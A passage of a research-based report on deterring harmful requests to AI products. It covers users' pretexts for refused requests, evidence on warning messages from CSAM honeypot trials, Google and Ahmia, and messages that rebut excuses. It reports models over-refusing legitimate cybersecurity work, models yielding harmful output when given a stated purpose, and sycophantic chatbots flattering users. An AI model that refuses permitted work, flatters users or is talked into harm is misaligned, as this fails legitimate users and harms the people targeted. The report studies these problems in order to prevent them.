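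Users can also come to believe their own excuses. A student who says "it's for a project" to get past a refusal may later decide that it really was for a project, much as dissonance theory would predict.

People with true reasons need a way to prove them, such as an account that a hospital or university has verified, although this confirms their job and not their purpose. Rebutting a pretext achieves little because the user already knows it is false, so the product should give it little weight. A message is more likely to sway a user who offers an excuse, because they believe it and might change their mind.

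### Why the wording rarely settles it

Even specialists find such requests hard to classify from the text. Yang and colleagues had three cybersecurity experts review 300 candidate requests separately and then discuss their disagreements. They kept 150 that all three accepted and classed 50 of those as "ambiguous", because the information had both good and bad uses or because it was unclear whether the user had permission. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes using an AI model to label requests as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone. The model tended to label requests "malicious", even some that were arguably dual-use.

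A classifier that treats a common excuse as a sign of harmful intent can wrongly flag many honest users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classified 34% of the English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, as fiction, using a broad definition that includes erotica and role-play. A few heavy users account for much of this, and the share falls to 7.1% if each user counts only once. Still, writing fiction is an ordinary use of a chatbot, so "it's for a story" will often be true.

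In an invented example, 1,000 users say a risky request is for a story, and 50 of them are lying. A detector that catches 80% of the liars and wrongly flags 10% of the honest users would flag 40 liars and 95 honest users, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. Nobody knows the real share of liars, but it is probably higher when the output would be just as useful outside the story.

Some models have refused honest users more often when the users said they were authorized. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that stated authorization, for instance by mentioning the competition, and 11.6% of the others.

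Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate statements of authorization with attempts to trick them. But students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a task sounded suspicious. The researchers therefore resubmitted refused prompts without these statements, and the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time.

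The samples behind these results are also small. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts included a statement of authorization. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate when a prompt combined such a statement with words like "exploit", seems to rest on about ten prompts.

Stating a profession made little difference in a more recent test. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared how often five models added a safety caveat to their answers. They did so in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 94.4% to self-described physicians and 89.6% to self-described researchers. However, some of the questions were about ladders and grease fires, and a caveat is much milder than a refusal.

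Models seem to give more information when users explain why they want it. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, with another AI model playing the user. The first replies supplied 10.5% to 37.6% of the information the user legitimately needed, depending on the model. Over conversations in which the user explained the purpose, the range rose to 37.0% to 75.2%. Objecting to a refusal without explaining the purpose didn't help.

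These explanations also led to more harmful output. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose by 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this rise may come from longer conversations, which offer more chances for a harmful reply, but the rise was smaller when the simulated user explained nothing. Every explanation in this test was true by design, but a dishonest user could give the same ones. The results therefore suggest that a model that takes honest users' explanations into account also becomes easier to deceive, though how much easier varies widely between models.

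One compromise is to answer doubtful requests only in general terms. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) warns that this isn't reliably safe, because an abstract answer can still reveal useful mechanisms or weak points. It seems better to consider how much harm the answer would do if the stated reason were false. For example, someone who pretends to be a nurse gains little from a warning already printed on the packet leaflet, while someone who lies about a classmate's consent to an image gets the complete image.

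### How often users justify requests or try again

No published study of chat logs appears to count how often people give reasons for harmful requests, or how often those reasons are true. The available figures cover refusals and what follows them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS, a collection of logs from a site where people compare chatbots, and under 1% in WildChat. Some users in these logs praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

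Many users can encounter a refusal even if only a small share of replies are refusals. If each reply had a 1% chance of being a refusal, someone who received 70 replies would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one. In practice, refusals must cluster among users who ask for risky things.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in the summer of 2024. About 42% of those who answered the question said a chatbot had refused them something, and about 28% said they had tried to get output that it had refused. Judging by the counts, roughly two thirds of people who had met a refusal had tried to get past one.

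The two thirds who did this didn't necessarily want to do harm. Respondents were about equally likely to say they did it for entertainment, to test the chatbot's limits or to get specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misread an innocent request. The survey didn't ask what people had requested or whether they had lied to get it. It also relied on their memories, and they may not have wanted to admit to the worst cases.

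Rephrasing is a normal reaction to an unhelpful answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examines chat logs in which some students rewrote a question after ChatGPT said it couldn't answer, others gave up, and one insulted the chatbot and left. ChatGPT had declined because it lacked an ability, such as seeing a picture, not because the requests were harmful. Treating every second attempt as a sign of bad intent would misjudge many people who had only worded something badly.

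Public logs may also be a poor guide to ordinary users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Copilot and found that their users differed enough to warrant caution in generalizing from WildChat.

In the first wave of *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of people who had posted toxic comments online, chatbots mentioned a removed comment and asked the person why they thought they had written it. Many said that their targets deserved it or that they had a right to free speech. These people weren't trying to get a chatbot to produce anything, so they had less reason than most to invent a pretext.

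Several people justified a comment and admitted fault in the same conversation. One blamed another man's disgusting remarks, then agreed that the reply was "something I shouldn't have" said. This suggests that some people readily give up their excuses when asked, although agreeing with a chatbot may also be an easy way to end the conversation.

### Chatbots as a source of excuses

People also ask chatbots whether their own behavior is acceptable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users repeatedly sought an AI system's approval for choices about dating, spending and drug use, and often adopted its moral judgments as their own. A chatbot may give users who want permission an excuse they hadn't thought of.

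*Beyond Overt Harm* (Miller, Meservy and Hart, 2026) tests how readily models provide such excuses in the workplace. Its benchmark, MoralRatBench, draws on Sykes and Matza's theory and has simulated users ask for help justifying an ethically questionable decision. It combines 12 techniques of neutralization with 20 workplace scenarios and 5 output formats, for a total of 1,200 cases per model. Each case has two turns, so the user can try again after the first reply. Another 40 scenarios contain ethical requests, to check that a model doesn't score well by refusing everything.

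The eight leading models that Miller and colleagues tested differed substantially. A model that refused at first didn't always keep refusing, so a single-turn test would overstate how well models resist. Models were also systematically worse at resisting some techniques, particularly those that used moral language.

Moral justifications could be difficult for a model to assess because they are sometimes valid. A manager who wants to hide a safety complaint might say that colleagues would lose their jobs if it became public. Concern for colleagues is a good reason for many decisions, and developers train models to take such concerns seriously. Sykes and Matza would call this manager's concern an appeal to higher loyalties, because it is used to excuse a cover-up. The model has to judge whether the loyalty justifies the act, and it can't do that by looking for selfish or hostile wording.

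In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts but often complied when asked to help with them. It refused completely in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious aim. People who believe their own excuses seldom describe their aims as malicious, so models may comply with their requests more often than with those of openly hostile users.

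MoralRatBench measures what models write, so it can't show whether a ready-made excuse changes what people do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this with 1,817 people, who did a version of the die-roll task with a single private roll, where honest reports would average 3.5. Most first read a short piece of advice encouraging either honesty or lying, written either by other people or by GPT-J, a language model trained on those people's examples.

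| Advice that participants read | Average reported roll |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Encouraging honesty, by a person | 3.92 |
| Encouraging honesty, by AI | 4.00 |
| Encouraging lying, by a person | 4.58 |
| Encouraging lying, by AI | 4.59 |
| Encouraging lying, by AI, with the source disclosed | 4.61 |

Except in the last row, participants who got advice knew only that there was an even chance it came from AI. Advice to lie raised the average report by about 15% and more than doubled the amount by which reports exceeded the honest average, from 0.48 to 1.09. Telling people that AI had written the advice made no difference, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment by the same team, with 1,572 people and an older model.

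The advice may have worked partly by giving people an excuse to lie. Among participants who knew the source, those who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than did those who had read advice to be honest (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100). When Leib and colleagues added people's views on justifiability, social norms and responsibility to their analysis, the estimated effect of dishonest AI advice fell by about a third. But people gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been defending a lie they had already told.

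Participants held themselves mostly responsible. On a scale from 0 (the participant was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was), the average was 28 for AI advisers and 27 for human ones. The advice seems to have made lying feel more acceptable without making it feel like someone else's doing. Participants hadn't asked for the advice, and each lie earned them at most £2.50, so the results are weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot to justify a serious wrong.

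### Flattery and feeling in the right

A chatbot can give users an excuse by telling them they did nothing wrong, even if it never recommends anything dishonest. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict.

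The study compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether the flattering one left people worse off than no chatbot. The other chatbot might instead have made them more self-critical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing a flattering chatbot with one that neither agrees nor disagrees and, in some studies, with one that challenges the user.

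Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warning people about a chatbot's flattery reduces its effect on them. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict with a flattering chatbot and showed some of them a banner throughout the chat. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

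The banners could still have small benefits, since the results are compatible with a reduction of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation in how much people felt in the right. Still, the pattern resembles what Leib and colleagues found when they disclosed the source of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. People may still accept a welcome excuse when they know it came from an unreliable source.

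*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against assuming that flattery makes people behave worse. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including some with moral trade-offs, such as how much money to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before everyone made their decisions. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first leaning than against it.

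In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, talking to a chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning on average. It narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the effect was no different in moral tasks. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. The gap narrowed less when the chatbot was instructed to flatter people more, which suggests that flattery did pull people towards their first choice. The most likely explanation for the overall narrowing is that the chatbot also told people things they hadn't considered, and that this usually influenced them more than the flattery did.

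Two differences help reconcile these results with the studies of conflicts. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a decision to make and could use new information, while people discussing a quarrel had already acted and might have had to admit that they had hurt somebody. The chatbots in the conflict studies also had instructions to take the user's side, which makes them closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's more flattering version than to an ordinary product. A man who asks a chatbot whether it was all right to make a fake nude of his former girlfriend is in a position more like that of the people who had quarrelled.

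It is less clear how long such effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats shifted people's judgments of immoral acts, and that the shift grew over two weeks. However, the chatbot had instructions to influence those judgments, and only 53 people took part. Nobody appears to have tested whether a flattering answer to one harmful request makes a person more likely to make another.

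## Warning messages at the moment of the attempt

For years, search engines and pornography sites have shown warnings to people looking for CSAM, and most of the behavioural evidence on warnings comes from these cases. There is fairly good evidence that a warning can interrupt a single attempt, but much less evidence about what people do next.

### What a warning can change

Deterrence theory, which goes back to the eighteenth-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, holds that people are less likely to commit a crime if they expect punishment to be certain, severe and swift. Criminologists have generally found that certainty deters more than severity. Deterrence depends more on what people believe about the punishment than on the punishment itself, since a law can't deter someone who has never heard of it.

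An online warning mainly changes how likely people think they are to be punished, since it doesn't lengthen sentences or speed up trials. Suppose a man believes that the police catch 1 in 1,000 people who make a certain kind of image, and that getting caught would be 500 times as bad as the image would be enjoyable. His expected loss is half his expected pleasure (500 ÷ 1,000), so he goes ahead. If a warning persuades him that the police catch 1 in 200, his expected loss rises to two and a half times the pleasure (500 ÷ 200) and he stops, even though the punishment is the same.

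A plain statement of the law can have the same effect on people who thought the act was legal, like some of the teenagers in Thorn's survey. But the effect may fade if a user ignores the warning a few times and nothing happens.

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues note in their literature review, *Online messages to reduce users’ engagement with child sexual abuse material*, that people's sense of danger seems to depend more on how bad an injury would be than on how likely it is. For example, a young man may ignore the label on a lawnmower but read the one on a chainsaw. A warning that mentions arrest might therefore work by bringing a frightening outcome to mind, without changing how likely people think it is.

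### The fake pornography site

People may not answer honestly if researchers ask whether a warning would stop them from looking at illegal pornography. Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues in Australia therefore ran honeypot studies, which record what visitors do on a fake but realistic site. A commercial agency built them a functioning fitness site for men, GetFit, and they advertised it on social media to young Australian men. One of the site's advertisements was a fake one for pornography, and the men who clicked on it didn't know they were in an experiment.

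*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) describes the first trial, in which 419 people clicked on an advertisement for a site called Just Barely Legal. The researchers sent 100 of them, chosen at random, straight to the entrance page. The others first saw one of four warnings, which filled the screen until they continued or left. Anyone who clicked "enter" got a message that the site was down for maintenance, so nobody saw any pornography.

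A later paper, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024), compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic ones, which encourage people to seek help. It covered 474 men. The odds ratios below are for leaving without trying to enter, relative to men who saw no warning.

| Paper | Warning | Participants | Tried to enter | Odds ratio |
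|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | 100 | 73% | 1 |
| 2021 | Harm to the viewer | 74 | 51% to 62% | below 2.64 |
| 2021 | Harm to the women shown | 65 | 51% to 62% | below 2.64 |
| 2021 | Police can trace IP addresses | 81 | 51% | 2.64 |
| 2021 | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% | 2.99 |
| 2024 | Deterrent, with an image | 117 | 35% | 5.02 |
| 2024 | Therapeutic, text only | 120 | 40% | 4.06 |
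| 2024 | Therapeutic, with an image | 137 | 47% | 3.05 |

The two papers probably share a control group. Each had 100 controls, and the odds ratios in the later paper imply that 73% of its controls tried to enter, the same share as in the earlier one. *Creating Honeypots to Prevent Online Child Exploitation* (Scanlan, Watters and colleagues, 2022) also compares messages from both papers with a single control group. If those 100 men were unusually keen to enter, the table overstates the effect of every warning.

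The warnings about police and the law clearly reduced attempts to enter, but the evidence that they worked better than the warnings about harm is weaker. In the 2021 paper, the best and worst warnings differed by 14 percentage points, which is just short of statistically significant on a standard two-sided test with groups this small.

### Whether fear of punishment did the work

The text-only therapeutic message, which offered help, kept out more men than either of the text-only threats. This suggests that the warnings didn't work only by making punishment seem likelier. The deterrent message with an image kept out the most men, but the therapeutic message did slightly worse with an image than without one. Prichard and colleagues concluded that all three messages in the later paper were effective and that images didn't make them more so.

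An offer of help might still raise the perceived risk, because it implies that somebody has noticed the search and considers it a problem. It might also make a man wonder whether he wants to become someone who needs help. The interruption may have mattered more than the wording, since every man who saw a warning had to make an extra click to reach the entrance page and the controls didn't. No group saw a neutral page with the same buttons, so the trials can't separate the effect of the message from that of the pause.

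In another experiment, too, a different warning worked better than threats of punishment. Silic and Black, as described by Prichard and colleagues, tested warnings against installing malicious software. Among people who saw no warning, 10% didn't install it. That rose to 34% among those told that the software broke security policy, 44% among those told that it was illegal and that someone was monitoring its use, and 63% among those told that it was dangerous to the user. The last figure probably won't carry over to someone making a fake nude of another person, because the software poses no such danger to its user.

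### Sharing a picture of a woman

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports the honeypot trial closest to the classmate case. This time the advertisement on GetFit offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. 528 people clicked on it between August 2019 and March 2020.

The researchers sent some people straight to the entrance page. Others first read a warning, endorsed by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. A third group saw the same text with a nine-second animation of a man who uploads an image and is then arrested.

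| Warning | Clicked the advertisement | Reached the entrance page | Tried to enter | Share of the whole group | Share of those who reached the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% | 64% |
| Text | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% | 78% |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% | 80% |

The odds of leaving were about 2.0 times as high with the text warning as with no warning, and about 2.5 times as high with the animated version. The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance.

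The last column shows that men who continued past a warning were more likely to try to enter than men who had never seen one, presumably because the less determined had already left. This fits the idea that warnings mostly turn away curious and opportunistic users. The warned groups also had two chances to leave, while the controls had one, so the extra step may again explain part of the effect.

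It is slightly odd that the warning worked so well, because it was about people who look under 18 and the advertisement asked for a picture of a woman. A man with a picture of his adult girlfriend could have decided that the warning didn't apply to him. Prichard and colleagues suggest that it may have made men worry about whether the whole site was legal. They also expect that a warning that named the offence of abusing adults' images would work even better on adults. That seems plausible, but this trial didn't test it.

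The trial stopped before anyone could upload anything. Some of the men may only have wanted free pornography and had no picture to share, so the results don't show how many would have shared one. A student who has already saved a classmate's photo and opened an undressing tool has gone further than a man who clicks on an advertisement, and may be harder to stop.

### What leaving a page means

"Barely legal" pornography presents adult performers as minors. The researchers used it as a proxy because they couldn't legally or ethically offer CSAM. Scanlan and colleagues consider it a close match because its central fantasy is sex between an adult and a minor.

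The advertised pornography was legal, however, which is a problem for a test of legal warnings. A man who clicks on an advertisement for legal pornography may be startled to read that he could be arrested. Someone looking for CSAM usually knows that it is illegal and has decided to look anyway, so he learns nothing new from the same warning. On the other hand, a threat of arrest is more believable when the act is plainly a crime. The trials can't show which of these differences matters more. Safe Online (2026) describes a project at Medical School Berlin that will run a more direct test by showing deterrence messages to pornography users who have searched for problematic terms.

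The trials also measured only whether men abandoned an attempt on one page, so the researchers couldn't tell whether those who left then opened a real site. Six of the 102 controls in the image-sharing trial never reached the entrance page, perhaps because it loaded slowly, so some people leave for reasons unrelated to fear or conscience.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, nevertheless rates these warnings "Effective", meaning they are likely to achieve their intended outcome. That rating is fair for getting people to leave a page but generous for keeping them away from CSAM, which is the goal CrimeSolutions lists.

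The effect may not last without the intervention. Searches for sexual images of children on Pornhub's British site rose again when a chatbot that accompanied its warning was switched off for a month, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

Warnings look less effective in interviews with people who have offended than they do in the trials. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants said they had never seen an online deterrence message, and those who had seen one said they carried on. Because all of them had gone on to offend, the sample leaves out anyone who saw a warning and stopped for good. The interviews show that warnings fail with some people but can't be used to estimate how often.

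### Google's warning box

Studies of search engines avoid the proxy problem because they cover real searches. After Google and Microsoft began using warnings and blocking against searches for CSAM, such searches appeared to fall by 67% in a year, according to research by Chad Steel that Scanlan and colleagues cite. The effect of the warnings cannot be separated from that of the blocking.

Google has placed a warning box above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) since 2013. Until February 2025 the box mainly told people how to report illegal material. Google then rewrote it, with advice from ten outside specialists, to stress the consequences of looking for CSAM and link to confidential help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new box reduced repeat searches. Some of the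 researchers work at Google, and the company hasn't released the data.

They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in nine countries that got the new box with the change over the same period in five European countries where Google showed no box before or after the new one was introduced. The nine countries included the United States, Germany and Australia.

Suppose the share of sessions with a repeat search falls from 50% to 44% where people see the new box, and from 50% to 48% where they don't. The box can't have caused the second group's fall of 2 percentage points, so the researchers would attribute only 4 of the first group's 6 points to the box. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the box.

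Umbach and colleagues analysed about 1.07 million sessions in which someone had searched for CSAM. They estimated that the new box reduced the share of sessions with another such search by 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0), or by 5.6 points when they included only European countries. The two groups' trends before the change were similar enough to pass a statistical check, but the researchers had only about three weeks of data from that period.

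The 3.8-point difference is between a new warning and an old one. It doesn't measure the effect of Google's box compared with no box, so a company that has never used a warning can't use it to predict the effect of its first one.

Search logs don't reliably show who has given up looking for CSAM. In March 2025 the arrest of a former Danish politician over CSAM led many people in Denmark to search for the story, and Google's classifier apparently counted some of them as looking for the material. The surge made the new box seem less effective for about two weeks. In the logs, a news reader who makes one such search and leaves looks the same as someone who has given up, and so does a person who closes Google and opens a dark web browser.

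Users clicked a link to help in only 0.73% of sessions across the nine countries, or about 5,000 sessions in the sample. In the United Kingdom, where the old box already had a help button, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Helplines in five countries also recorded more visitors. The increase ranged from about one visitor a day in Ireland to 33 in the UK and 58 in Germany, though the German figure is uncertain.

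### Warnings on the dark web

Ahmia is a search engine for sites on the Tor network, which hides its users' IP addresses and is often called the dark web. Ahmia blocks any search containing one of 1,281 banned terms and shows a warning page with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 days in 2025, during which 3.1 million of Ahmia's 19.6 million searches triggered a warning.

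For the first 70 days, Ahmia kept its existing page. For the next 70 it used a redesigned page with nine different messages. One was neutral and simply described the programme. The other eight covered four themes, each in a negative and a positive version:

1. The law: searchers risk arrest, or can reduce that risk by getting help.
2. Harm: searching adds to the harm to children, or getting help can stop it.
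3. Control: searchers shouldn't dwell on what keeps them from getting help, or will find it easier than they think.
4. Distress: searching is likely to cause shame and anxiety, or getting help can relieve them.

Ahmia usually showed one message all day, but every tenth day it chose a message at random for each warning. The seven randomised days covered 162,873 warnings and give the fairest comparison, since every message appeared on the same days. Users clicked the help link in 12.17% of warnings with the neutral message. All eight other messages did better, with click-through rates of roughly 13% to 20% (odds ratios from 1.12 to 1.76). The negative message about harm to children did best, followed by the positive one, and the two about distress did worst of the eight.

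Fear of arrest may deter people less on Tor, where the police can't easily trace an IP address. The GetFit trials and the Ahmia experiment also measured different things. Someone who closes the window after reading that he could be arrested counts as a success on GetFit but as a failure on Ahmia, because he didn't click for help. The results could therefore mean that legal warnings are better at making people leave and messages about harm are better at making them seek help. They don't settle whether such messages work by answering an excuse.

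The click-through rate for the whole site rose by 6.9 percentage points, from 8.73% before the redesign to 15.67% afterwards. Wording can't explain all of that, because Ahmia also replaced a stack of separate panels with a single page built around the help programme. The neutral message had little persuasive content, yet its rate was 3.4 points above the old page's, about half of the total rise. Perhaps roughly half of the improvement therefore came from the layout and half from the messages.

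The rate of banned searches didn't measurably change, at 15.8% of all searches both before and after the redesign. After allowing for existing trends, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.13. That range includes a fall to about 12% or a rise to between 17% and 18%, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

This was also a weak test of deterrence. People see the warning only after making a banned search, so it can only affect their later searches, and Ahmia doesn't identify returning users. The old page was also a warning, and banned searches had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while Ahmia's total traffic doubled. Some users may have been deterred in those years, while others may just have learned that Ahmia wouldn't give them what they wanted.

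### Why the click rates differ so much

About one warning in six on the redesigned Ahmia page led to a click for help, compared with one session in 137 on Google. This does not mean that dark web users are twenty times as willing to get help.

The difference in how the two studies count clicks probably doesn't explain the gap. Ahmia's rate is clicks per warning, and Google's is the share of sessions with at least one click. Someone who sees three warnings and clicks once has a rate of 33% by Ahmia's method and 100% by Google's. Counting by session would tend to raise Google's figure, unless many Ahmia users clicked on several links or came back to click again. If Google's sample included the weeks before the new box appeared, its figure is a little low, and the rate after the change would have been closer to 0.9%.

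The page design is a more likely explanation. Google shows its box above its normal results, which for these searches are mostly news and educational pages, so people can scroll past it. Ahmia blocks the search and shows a page with little to click on except the help programme and a survey. Ahmia's redesign suggests how much the layout can matter. Some people who got no results may also have clicked out of curiosity or in the hope that the link would lead to what they were looking for.

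Anonymity probably matters too. A person on Tor can open a page about sexual interest in children with little fear of being identified, whereas a Google user may be signed in under their own name. Google's figure also excludes anyone who read the phone number and dialled it themselves.

Finally, the two sites warn different people. Google's classifier responded to about 20 million searches a month before the change, including some by people following the news, who don't need help. Ahmia's banned terms include ordinary sexual words such as "porn", so some of the people it warned weren't looking for CSAM either. But people who search there have taken the trouble to install special software, and more of them may think the warning applies to them.

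The data don't show how much each of these differences contributes. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), by the Finnish organisation Protect Children, includes survey results that are also relevant to the Ahmia figure. Among people searching for CSAM who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information. Three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. That figure combines two different outcomes, since someone can reflect on their behaviour and still search again the next day.

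### Banners for computer intruders

Unlike the visitors to GetFit, people who break into computers have already committed the offence when they see the warning. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers for intruders to attack, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. Some displayed a warning banner once an intruder had got in. The researchers recorded 1,058 break-ins in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second.

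The banner shortened break-ins, but it didn't reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders carry on but limit what they do to lower the risk of getting caught. For repeated break-ins, the effect was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, perhaps because these were more valuable to the intruders.

Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, later found that the banner had no statistically significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. A shorter intrusion may therefore do just as much damage.

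Poor wording could partly explain these results. Prichard and colleagues criticise an official American anti-hacking banner as unclear. It has four dense sentences about penalties, monitoring and consent, which an intruder in a hurry is unlikely to finish. Still, the results fit the distinction between mundane and predatory offenders. People who have already decided to act may respond to a warning by acting faster or more carefully.

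For an AI product, the equivalent might be a committed user who sees a warning and makes three images instead of ten, or who switches to an account that isn't in their name. Making fewer images would benefit the people in them, but switching to a harder-to-trace account would not. Someone counting requests per account could mistake that switch for success.

### From the search box to the prompt box

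These trials all took place on search engines, fake pornography sites or computers set up as targets, and none involved a generative AI product. The closest evidence from a chatbot is the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which warning banners did little to reduce the influence of flattery. The participants weren't trying to do anything harmful, so the experiment can't show how a warning would affect someone who was.

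The basic situation carries over, because a person types or uploads something and the product can respond before giving them what they want. A clear warning seems likely to turn away some curious and opportunistic users of an image tool, as it did in the image-sharing trial. The size of the effect is a guess. That trial's fall of 17 to 22 percentage points is the difference between a full-screen warning and no warning, among men who had only clicked on an advertisement. Google's 3.8 points is the difference between two versions of a less intrusive box.

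An AI company may be able to make a more believable threat than Ahmia can. Many AI products require an account and keep records, and the Internet Watch Foundation has seen offenders warn each other about this. A company that keeps such records could say so when a user makes the request, which would make getting caught seem more certain without exaggerating the risk. Younger users may be harder to convince. In a 2011 study that Prichard and colleagues cite, adolescents rated a warning that the police might be called as less effective than adults did, possibly because the adolescents didn't believe it. Prichard and colleagues expect a simple statement of the law to avoid this problem.

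Deciding when to show a warning is harder for a chatbot than for a search engine. Ahmia can check searches against a list of banned words, but the wording of a chatbot request is rarely enough to tell whether the request is harmful. The decision is easier for an image tool, which can show a notice whenever someone uploads a photo of a person and asks to remove their clothes.

In that case, though, the company should probably refuse instead. Prichard and colleagues point out that safety specialists regard warnings as a last resort, for hazards that nobody can remove or guard against. By that standard, a warning makes most sense for requests that a company has good reason to allow but can't fully check, such as editing a photo of someone who may not have agreed to it.

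People who use a chatbot all day might also stop noticing a warning that appears often. Prichard and colleagues say that varying the warning's appearance and making users respond before they can continue can reduce this habituation. They also cite a survey of more than 6,000 people who had just seen a real online warning, which found that people mostly reacted to the particular situation rather than out of habit. Those warnings were not about requests to a chatbot, so a company would still need to check whether its own users keep reading its warnings.

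AI companies are well placed to run a better trial than any of these. A company could randomly show users a warning, a neutral page with the same buttons, or nothing. The neutral page would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the extra click. Because users have accounts, the company could also track who repeated the request over the following weeks, which wasn't possible in the GetFit or Ahmia trials. It still couldn't tell whether a user who gave up had gone to another company's tool.

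## Messages that answer the excuse

An anti-neutralization message tries to stop people by answering their excuse, whereas a notice about arrest can stop even someone who has no excuse. If anti-neutralization messages change what people do, that would support the last of the four premises behind this kind of design, that blocking an excuse reduces the behaviour it excuses. The messages about harm to children that got the most clicks on Ahmia may have worked by answering an excuse.

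### What such a message contains

The message names the excuse, gives a fact that defeats it and offers the person something else to do. Suppose a man has uploaded a photo of a colleague to an image tool and thinks, "it's fake, so nobody is hurt". He might see this:

> The woman in this photo is real. People have felt humiliated by images like the one you asked for, even when everyone knew they were fake. You can stop now, and we'll delete the photo. If you'd like to talk to someone about this, here is a confidential helpline.

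A legal threat would look more like this:

> Making a sexual image of someone without her consent is a crime here. We keep a record of every request and can pass it to the police.

The threat can stop a man who hates his colleague, if he believes it. The first message gives him no reason to stop, because he wants to hurt her. It can only influence someone who would rather not hurt her and has avoided thinking about the harm. But its effect doesn't depend on the local law or the chance of getting caught.

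The two kinds of message overlap when the excuse is about the law. A teenager who learns that deepfake nudes are illegal can no longer excuse making them as legal, and also has a reason to worry.

The fact also has to fit the excuse. A man who plans to keep the picture to himself would need a different fact, and a short notice doesn't have room for many.

### A ten-minute course on deepfakes

University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* has more room, since it takes about ten minutes. It tells three stories, each about one excuse:

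1. The joke: a friend puts Laura and Jamie into a fake intimate film scene and posts it in a group chat, clearly labelled as a deepfake. Jamie feels humiliated and stops speaking to many of the group.
2. The private image: Doug edits pictures of Zoe, an old friend he has a crush on, into pornographic videos. He says this is the same as a fantasy because he doesn't share them. Zoe finds out and is upset.
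3. The public figure: friends share a crude fake of a celebrity insulting herself. She later cries in an interview about the mockery, and about people sending her sexual fakes of herself.

After each story, users write at least 15 words. They apologize to Jamie, explain to Doug why Zoe is upset, or describe how the celebrity might feel. The toolkit then shows them a rebuttal of the excuse and asks whether they agree.

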